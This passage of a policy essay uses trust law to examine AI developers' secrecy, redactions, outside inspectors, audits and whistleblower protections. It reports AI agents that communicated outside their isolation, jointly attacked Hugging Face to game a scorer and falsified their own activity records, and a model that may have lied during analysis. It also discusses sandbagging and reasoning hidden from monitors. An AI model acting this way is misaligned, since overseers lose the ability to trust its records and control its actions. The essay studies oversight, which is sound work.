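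Trust law partly supports the condition about less restrictive means. Before refusing Ivan Erceg, the judges considered redacted copies and inspection only by lawyers. But no general rule requires a trustee to find the narrowest possible redaction. Editing a technical document takes experts' time, and an attacker may combine several passages that look harmless separately. The condition therefore requires a less restrictive alternative only when it would work about as well.

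Companies do redact more than they need to. METR thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report with one incident completely removed. It had given a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and asked it to look for omissions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model rated this incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and suggested that the company could have described it abstractly. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. Publishing an unwelcome review is better than hiding it, even though a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

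The case for admitting that something has been withheld is mainly ethical. The law doesn't require trustees who keep their minutes private to give beneficiaries a list of what the minutes contain. It comes closest to requiring an admission when a steward cuts a passage without marking the gap, because what remains may be a half-truth. SB 53 now requires AI developers to describe their redactions in the documents it covers. When admitting the omission would reveal the secret, as in the bank-encryption example, the steward should at least tell an inspector.

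Keeping a complete record is the condition with the firmest basis in trust law, because it is part of the duty to account. Lawyers may object that people will write less frankly if an investigator can read the file later. Some will, but they would then have to defend their decision without evidence. It is less clear how long the record should be kept. California's five years may be too short if a model stays in use for longer. Illinois has a better rule for audits. It requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

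An independent check has a basis in trust law too, because a court can always supervise a trustee. But the court waits for somebody to sue, and people can't sue over a secret they don't know about. Routine inspection goes beyond trust law and rests on ethics or a statute. In Illinois, auditors must get unredacted versions of what developers publish, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

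An inspector may leak the material or become too friendly with the company. A power to inspect may also go unused. According to Anthropic's announcement, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but the Trust had not done so by the time of the August report. METR's reviews are useful evidence that a company can show secrets to an outsider, though Anthropic chose to allow them.

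The case for a review date is almost entirely ethical. No rule of trust law makes a trustee's private reasons public after a certain number of years. The nearest legal support is *Breakspear*, where the trustees' refusal to show the children their father's letter was reasonable at first but would stop being reasonable once they asked a court to approve their plans. The moral argument is that reasons for secrecy expire, but nobody has much incentive to revisit the decision when they do. For example, a patch makes a flaw less dangerous, and a launch date is no longer secret once the product launches.

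Automatic publication would be reckless for some documents, since the recipe for a pathogen may be as dangerous in twenty years as it is today. Someone other than the person who decided to withhold those documents should instead review them on a set date.

### Who should have to prove it

In trust law, who must make the case for or against disclosure depends on the document. A trustee who refuses to show a close beneficiary the deed and accounts must justify the refusal, but the burden is mostly on the beneficiary when the document records the trustee's reasons.

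Some safety laws require companies to justify their secrecy claims. When a California business says that part of its chemical accident plan is a trade secret, a public agency must review the claim and protect only secrets that are "properly substantiated", according to the state law reproduced in the Petaluma Municipal Code. Hattingh notes that federal law on hazardous chemicals lets members of the public ask the government to challenge a secrecy claim.

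An AI steward should normally have to justify withholding a document, for the same reason that a trustee has to explain gaps in his own records. The steward has the document and may gain from withholding it, while the evidence its critics would need is probably in a file they cannot see.

The standard of proof for withholding a document has to depend on the harm that publication could cause. A civil court usually asks what is more likely than not. If a steward could show only a 10% chance that a document would help someone kill thousands of people, it would lose under that test, and publication could not be reversed. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, the steward should need to show only a credible way in which publication could cause it. When the harm is a commercial loss, the steward should have to identify a particular advantage that a rival would gain and show that the public can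 understand the risk without the withheld passage. Fear of blame should never count as a reason to withhold.

The steward can offer its proof in private, since a public explanation of why a recipe would work may be as dangerous as the recipe. Until someone has decided whether to publish the document, it should go to the inspector but stay out of public view. This avoids a disastrous publication and removes the steward's incentive to delay. If the steward refuses to let anyone independent see the document, it has not met its burden of proof.

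### Four documents

Larkfield, an invented developer, says it develops AI for everyone's benefit, but it has four documents it would rather not publish. Some of the *Erceg* factors, such as a reader's motives and closeness to the trust, do not help when the reader is the whole public. The useful factors are the kind of document, its confidentiality, whether it discloses reasons, how disclosure would affect other people, and whether redaction or restricted inspection would work.

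Ivan Erceg's barrister suggested releasing core documents first and letting his client apply for more if those raised questions. The court refused because of Ivan's conduct, but disclosure in stages suits Larkfield well. The periods in the table are illustrative because no trust rule sets them.

| Document | The public | Independent inspector | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-risk test result | General subject, failure rates and Larkfield's decision, by release or within 30 days of the test, whichever is sooner | Everything, within days | Biosecurity officials see everything at once; other developers get a confidential warning |
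| List of security weaknesses | Totals by severity and age every quarter; useful details 90 days after repair | The full list, at any time | Customers and suppliers at risk get an immediate warning |
| Minutes of a release decision | A statement of reasons on release day; redacted minutes after three years | Full minutes before release | A regulator investigating the decision sees the full minutes on request |
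| Report of a harmless failure | The full report without personal details, within 30 days of repair | The full report, within days | Anyone whose data or systems were involved hears at once |

In the biological test, an unreleased model supplied a missing step in making a virus more dangerous in 14 of 50 attempts, but in only 2 with its safeguards on. The prompts and answers would help an attacker, so Larkfield has a proper purpose in withholding them. It should review them every year without promising ever to release them. Larkfield should disclose the rates, even though they could draw attention to the model, because people need them to judge whether it should be released at all. If the model is already in public use and the safeguard is failing, Larkfield could reasonably delay publishing the rates briefly while it makes repairs, if the inspector agrees.

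The list of weaknesses contains 40 entries, six of them serious. It is hard to redact, because the technical details that make an entry informative would also help thieves. Larkfield can instead publish totals, which would show if two of the serious weaknesses had gone unrepaired for more than a year. Larkfield will be tempted to call that fact dangerous to publish because it is embarrassing. The totals alone should not help a thief much, though the inspector could allow a delay if there were so few weaknesses that a total pointed to one of them. Once Larkfield repairs a weakness, it should need a strong reason to keep the weakness secret, though it may still withhold details that would expose other companies with the same one.

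According to the minutes, the head of safety wanted two more weeks of testing, and the chief executive refused because a rival was about to launch. Under trust law, a trustee could withhold these minutes because they disclose the trustee's reasons. But that rule mainly protects frank discussion of relatives and their troubles, which a release decision does not involve. Ethically, the company should disclose more than trust law requires. On release day, it should tell the public who decided, on what evidence, whether safety staff objected and why it went ahead.

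Publishing the full minutes immediately would be a mistake, because the directors would start making their decisions outside the recorded meetings. A delay lets them speak more freely. The inspector needs the minutes before the release, while an objection could still change something. Larkfield may remove the names of junior staff and legal advice about its own defense. It can no longer treat the rival's launch as a commercial secret once both products are on sale.

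The last document reports that Larkfield's staff accidentally switched off the system that monitors a model's internal use. It stayed off for 19 days. Staff then checked the logs, found no misuse and repaired the fault. Publishing the document without the names would endanger nobody, reveal no trade secret and break no confidence. The only remaining reason to withhold it is to avoid blame, which fails the first condition. An inspector should still confirm that the failure was harmless, because Larkfield has an interest in finding that it was.

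Anthropic's August report contains a real example on a larger scale. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors could use its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that Anthropic searched the transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse, and disclosed the episode about four months after it ended. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the episode still mattered because it changed Anthropic's assessment of risk. Anthropic said the discovery made other unknown failures of the same kind more likely, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". People who had relied on the February estimate could not have known it was wrong until Anthropic told them.

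## Inspectors who see what the public cannot

An outsider with access to Anthropic's records might have noticed the missing filters before the company did. An inspector like this can read a dangerous or confidential file without making it public, and then tell the public whether something is wrong. Trust law has long let one person read a trust's papers on another's behalf, and it has rules about who is fit to do so.

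### Reading the papers for somebody else

The simplest arrangement is to use a professional adviser, such as the accountant who reads Daniel's valuations for Maya. A judge can require the accountant to give an undertaking, a formal promise to the court, to keep the figures secret. Breaking it can be contempt of court. The accountant can still tell Maya whether the price looks fair, so the arrangement works when she can act on a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

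American law goes further by allowing "silent trusts", which may be kept secret from their own beneficiaries. Ruth might fear that a grandchild who learns of a fortune at nineteen will drop out of university, so she could use the deed to forbid Daniel to mention the trust. Section 105 of the Uniform Trust Code lists the duties that a deed can't remove. The full version requires a trustee to tell qualified beneficiaries aged 25 or over that the trust exists, who the trustee is and that they can ask for reports. He must also answer their reasonable requests for information. But the Code's drafters came to treat these two rules as optional for states, and many have altered or dropped them. Delaware lets a deed keep a beneficiary uninformed for a period.

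Some states allow a compromise in which someone else receives the information instead of the beneficiary. *Agents in Secrecy*, a law review note, calls this person an "information surrogate"; "designated representative" is also a common name. In Ohio, a deed can excuse the trustee from informing current beneficiaries only if it names a surrogate, who must act in good faith to protect them.

Florida's rules mainly keep the representative separate from the trustee. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 736.0306*, a deed may name a representative or authorise somebody to choose one, but it can't give that choice to a trustee. A serving trustee can't act as the representative either. PTM Legal's *Legal Commentary on Fla. Stat. § 736.0306* adds that a deed can't override these limits, though a former trustee may qualify. Daniel therefore can't check himself or choose the person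 who checks him.

A representative's interests may also conflict with the beneficiary's. States deal with this differently when someone represents a person with similar interests, such as an unborn child. Arent Fox's *Virtual Representation Statues Chart* (2022) shows that Alabama, Arizona and Arkansas make an exception for conflicts of interest, while Alaska instead tests whether the representation is adequate.

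These rules matter because a bad representative can be worse than none. A Florida representative can "represent and bind" the beneficiary. If Daniel reports a reckless loan to the representative and she does nothing, the grandchild may lose the right to sue over it. A representative therefore needs enough skill to recognise the reckless loan and enough freedom to challenge it in court. An AI inspector can't bind the public this way, but a favourable report may still reassure people who would otherwise have asked questions.

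### Redactions with reasons

California's SB 53 does not provide an inspector to check redactions on the public's behalf, though the description that must accompany each redaction would show an inspector where to look. The developer makes the redaction, writes the justification and stores the original, and no official has to approve any of it. Readers may learn only that the passage is a trade secret. The attorney general can sue over a violation of the law but would first need a reason to suspect one.

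Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a short outline for legislation, has looser rules, which would let developers redact "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets. The first category would cover the passage in Anthropic's 2026 report that METR considered commercially sensitive but not intellectual property.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks, has an open-ended list of grounds for redacting its risk reports, including privacy and contracts with third parties. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction, though it warns that the reasons it gives will often be "very high-level". It can use this list for reports it publishes voluntarily, but SB 53's shorter list governs any document the law requires.

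Marked redactions are more informative when an outsider has compared the redacted report with the full one. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred. This gave readers some assurance that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the report.

### Filing in confidence

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The summaries are normally due every three months, but Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries may cover models that the public has never heard of.

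The developer doesn't choose or pay this inspector, so the office doesn't need to please it. But the office reads only what the developer wrote. The section doesn't give officials access to the assessment behind the summary, the model or the people who tested it. The right to redact covers documents a developer publishes, so it doesn't obviously extend to these filings. But a developer can leave something out of a summary, provided the result isn't materially misleading.

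The office mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and may have few staff who can tell a careful AI assessment from a careless one. SB 53 gives the office no power to stop a developer from using a model, even if an official thinks it is too dangerous. Confidential filing is still useful because it creates a dated record outside the company. If a disaster follows, an investigator can compare what the developer told the state with its own files.

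### Reviewing the full report

An outside reviewer can test what a company has written. METR's 2025 review, which took about ten weeks, examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of its own critical review and samples of test data, and let the team question staff over Slack.

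METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements that had to be true for the argument to hold. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. Another was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person. It found no substantial inconsistency, though one interview is weak evidence. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

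The checklist produced the most useful result of the review. AI companies often read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. If training penalises the model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been wrong without anyone lying, and someone who read only the public report would have had little chance of discovering the error.

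METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would expose a model that concealed its aims. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed nine minor and three significant problems, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier ones. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

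In March 2026 METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, but found several steps in Anthropic's argument weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence was sensible to consider, but it existed only because Anthropic had released the model before the review was finished, so a reviewer deciding whether to allow the release wouldn't have had it.

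#### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's scaling policy, in the version dated July 2026, requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the official in charge of the policy can each decide that this is the case, which is better than leaving the decision to one executive. But a heavily redacted report on a model that could help make biological weapons would require review only if the model had also crossed the research threshold or the Trust requested a review.

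Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Trust must approve the selection. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy's rules on reviewers don't specify who pays them. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic is legally forbidden to share or must withhold to protect its legal rights. They may not publish confidential information, but they can criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

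However, the reviewers' objections may come too late to matter. Anthropic's executives approve a report before sending it to the board and the Trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of that. Anthropic then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy doesn't oblige the company to change course if they disagree, though the company says it wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and Trust conduct theirs. Accountants also check a company's books after the money is spent, but a released model can do harm before the review is finished.

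### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to run its analysis.

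The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible, and many looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some also learned to falsify parts of their own activity records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. An inspector of AI systems can't assume that records are accurate just because the people keeping them are honest, since the system under inspection may have altered them.

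METR's return visits improved the evidence. On the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in a draft that these were incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 records chosen by a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

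OpenAI still decided what the investigation covered. It fixed the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part and how they reasoned. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how good its own investigation and repairs were. METR therefore examined the agents much more than the company. The public could learn from the report why the agents attacked, but not whether OpenAI's managers had been careless.

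According to The Decoder's summary, METR also said that a thorough investigation of such an incident requires investigators to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators interviewed staff and had most of the records, but they couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too.

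A more unusual limitation was that the team relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up about 5% of the attacking agents. Its three members couldn't read over a thousand very long records in six days, so they used the model to analyse them. METR noticed the model uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. A reviewer could reduce this problem by repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model, if the steward permits it.

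OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't public. METR stated at the front of its report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This helps readers, though they have to trust METR's statement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

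An investigation that starts after an attack can't prevent it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the nonprofit Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model wouldn't have caught the Hugging Face problem either, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman pledged to let outsiders work inside their companies. Several developers also promised independent auditors or evaluators in the White House accord they signed that month.

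Anthropic acted first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety and would instead show more to evaluators, who would share evidence and conclusions with the public. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes the terms. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. The report also says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers published.

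Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, so METR's terms don't apply to every evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may contest. METR is in the third tier, which gives it access like an employee's and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

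A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table shows what each company's evaluators are doing and the main restriction on their work.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
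| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Accenture's Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | More limited access and publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
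| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six-week pilot |

The two companies' programmes differ most in contact with staff. Altman had promised "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee can't privately report something awkward through this channel, and OpenAI's dismissal of researchers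 over outside contacts gives staff another reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also has a procedure for information that assessors learn informally. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Checking a rumour before publishing it is reasonable, but asking the company to confirm it may reveal which engineer talked.

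Apollo's other terms with OpenAI are better. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons but agreed not to withhold it for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same rule applies to redactions. OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind a finding, in which case readers can't check Apollo's conclusion.

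Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. His assessment seems fair. The terms might be adequate for a pilot, but an employee wouldn't recognise them as employee access.

#### Audits under state law

A company can withdraw a voluntary invitation, which is the main reason to put inspection into law. California's SB 53 does little of this. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new model, must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so.

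Illinois has gone further by giving auditors a legal right to the unredacted text, so they don't have to negotiate for it. But the right covers only documents, and METR's experience suggests that auditors also need to question staff and test models.

Someone must also check the auditors. AB 1405, a bill proposed in California in 2025, would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. This is closer to how financial accountants are supervised than to anything in trust law.

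### Doubts about the inspectors

Most of these inspectors depend on the steward for access. This can make them less useful, just as Maya's accountant would be if Daniel could lock him out after one critical letter. When METR worked at OpenAI, it knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It admitted that this influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its findings.

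An inspector with a public list of what it couldn't see has some leverage, as METR's second and third visits to OpenAI suggest. A legal right of access or a court order would be stronger, and California may now seek a court order. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a party to a lawsuit can ask a judge to make the other side hand over documents. OpenAI can contest the request, but it can't simply end the relationship.

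An inspector can also become too close to the company it inspects. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture might still pass the tests for outside reviewers in Anthropic's scaling policy, which bars a financial interest in Anthropic and warns against reviewers whose success depends "entirely" on AI companies. Accenture has thousands of other clients, but it could still lose valuable work by publishing harsh findings, so Anthropic should extend the rule to substantial business partnerships.

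METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. Its free use of OpenAI's models was less troubling than a fee would have been, because METR used them for the investigation. Less obvious conflicts remain because the field is small and an evaluator may hope to work for a developer one day. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help if the periods are long enough. An independent body could also choose the inspectors and pay them from a levy on all developers. This would be closer to Florida's rule that a trustee can't pick the beneficiary's representative. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction by giving its Trust a veto over reviewers of its risk reports.

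Each additional inspector could leak a secret or lose a laptop, but how much this adds to the risk depends on how many people already know the secret. Anthropic says it shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so six outsiders would increase that number by at most 3%. Inspectors may be more attractive targets than ordinary employees if they can see information from several teams or, as METR now can, several companies. Having them work on company equipment at company premises reduces the danger, and few inspectors need the model's weights or the full recipe for a weapon. The risk is a reason to limit what inspectors can copy or take away, but a much weaker reason to exclude them.

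An inspection team can also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasts METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks, who rotate and have decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. An inspection can still be useful if it samples records without notice, because the company won't know which ones the inspector will open. But the inspector should say how much it sampled, so that readers don't mistake a sample for a full audit.

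The public still has to trust METR, because most people can't assess its methods. But this requires less faith than trusting OpenAI, since METR doesn't profit from releasing a model. METR also discloses in its reports how many employees it interviewed, which questions were out of scope and what was missing from its data, so readers can judge how far to rely on its conclusions.

The public can also judge an inspector by whether it ever finds anything unwelcome to its host. METR made Anthropic correct a claim about how it had trained its models, and told OpenAI's readers that the investigation had left out the company's safeguards. Neither company had to stop anything as a result. Under almost all of these arrangements, an inspector who objects can publish the objection, within limits, but must rely on a regulator, a court or the steward's own directors to act on it.

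## Employees who disclose what the steward keeps secret

An inspector can ask only for records she has reason to think exist, and the people who know about other records are usually the steward's employees. Suppose Daniel hires a bookkeeper, Helen, who promises to keep the trust's business private. She discovers that 30,000 he recorded as roof repairs went to his daughter's company, which has never done such work. Maya can't learn this from the accounts because they are false.

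If Helen tells Maya, she is only passing on what Daniel should have disclosed. But if she also mentions the brother's medical bills, she breaks a confidence that Daniel was right to keep. An employee of an AI steward can face the same choice, but her legal position is weaker than Helen's because the public has no legal right to the company's files. She has to justify speaking by pointing to wrongdoing or danger.

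### When confidence gives way

A person who receives private information on trust has a duty of confidence not to use it or pass it on without permission. Employees owe this duty to their employers, usually under a written contract, though English law imposes it even without one. The classic limit on the duty comes from *Gartside v Outram* (1856). A firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing how it did business, and he replied that the firm had been cheating its customers. The judge, Sir William Page Wood, held that this would be a good defence if true, because there is "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity".

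Later judges extended the rule beyond crime and fraud. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1968), a laundry company's former sales manager had given a newspaper documents that he said showed secret price-fixing. Lord Denning thought the rule covered any misconduct that the public interest required someone to reveal, but said the employee should tell a person with a proper interest in hearing it. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), the Court of Appeal did not require misconduct. Two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines had given the press internal papers that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The court allowed publication because courts might be convicting innocent drivers.

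English judges now weigh the public interest in keeping a confidence against the public interest in disclosure. This test suits AI, where a company can create many dangers without breaking the law. For example, an employee who thinks a model could escape from its test environment may be unable to name any law the company has broken.

American law relies more on contracts and statutes. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, or a disclosure to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

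These rules mostly determine whether an employer can sue. They don't stop it from dismissing an employee, and most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. An employer can also use money to discourage criticism. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

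### Whom an employee should tell

The best-known test of when an employee may go public comes from Richard De George's textbook *Business Ethics*, first published in 1982. Her company's product or policy must threaten serious harm, and she must have told her immediate superior and then tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary. De George thinks she has a duty to go public only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to believe that speaking out will prevent the harm. These conditions give the employer a chance to fix the problem and don't require the employee to ruin her career for nothing.

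Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that the test doesn't fit some of the most admired cases. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He testified after it had broken apart and killed seven people, too late to prevent the harm. Davis thought complicity justifies whistleblowing, so an employee should speak if her silence would make her own work part of a serious wrong. A tester would be in this position if her company published her favourable results and hid the rest.

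Davis better explains why the tester should speak, but De George's conditions are more useful for deciding whom she should tell. They work best if they get stricter the further the information goes. With advanced AI, an employee often can't show that harm will happen, so showing a credible risk of serious harm should be enough.

Employees need the least justification when they tell a manager. An honest worry is enough, because the information stays inside the company and a mistaken report does little harm.

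An employee who approaches a regulator should reasonably believe that there is a danger or a breach of the law. She doesn't need proof, since officials can demand documents and keep them confidential. De George would require her to exhaust internal channels before going public, but it would be a mistake to extend that condition to regulators, because a manager who hears the complaint first may have time to delete the evidence.

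Disclosure to an outside safety organisation is harder to judge. If the company has invited evaluators in, an employee who answers their questions within the agreed scope doesn't break confidentiality. If it hasn't, she should have a reason for not going to a regulator, such as a lack of officials who understand the problem. She should also choose people who will keep the secret, and tell them only what they need to know. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs a service that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. An employee could use it to find out whether her fear is reasonable before she discloses anything.

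Disclosure to the press requires the strongest justification, because nobody can recall a published story and its readers include people who might misuse it. The employee should have solid evidence of a serious problem, and other channels should have failed or be plainly hopeless. Even then, she should withhold hazardous details. A reporter can tell the public that a model failed a biological-weapons test without seeing the prompts.

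Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 similarly sets the lightest conditions for protecting a worker who tells her employer and the strictest for one who tells a newspaper. It has no separate category for safety organisations, so a worker who told one without her employer's permission would usually have to meet the stricter conditions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to the Free Press Journal. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

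Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In the summer of 2026, employees at several AI companies discussed new models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging developers not to build such models. Balesni shared it on an internal OpenAI channel, and he and colleagues later wrote a similar proposal. Greenblatt also helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation.

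On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

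#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason. It also said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

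#### What the researchers say

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

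Wang's dispute is about an executive's email. In a post on X that Financial Express quotes, she says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and did not revoke it when she asked. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. The OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what in her conduct the company objected to.

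Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

#### The letter

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety specialists. OpenAI said it agreed.

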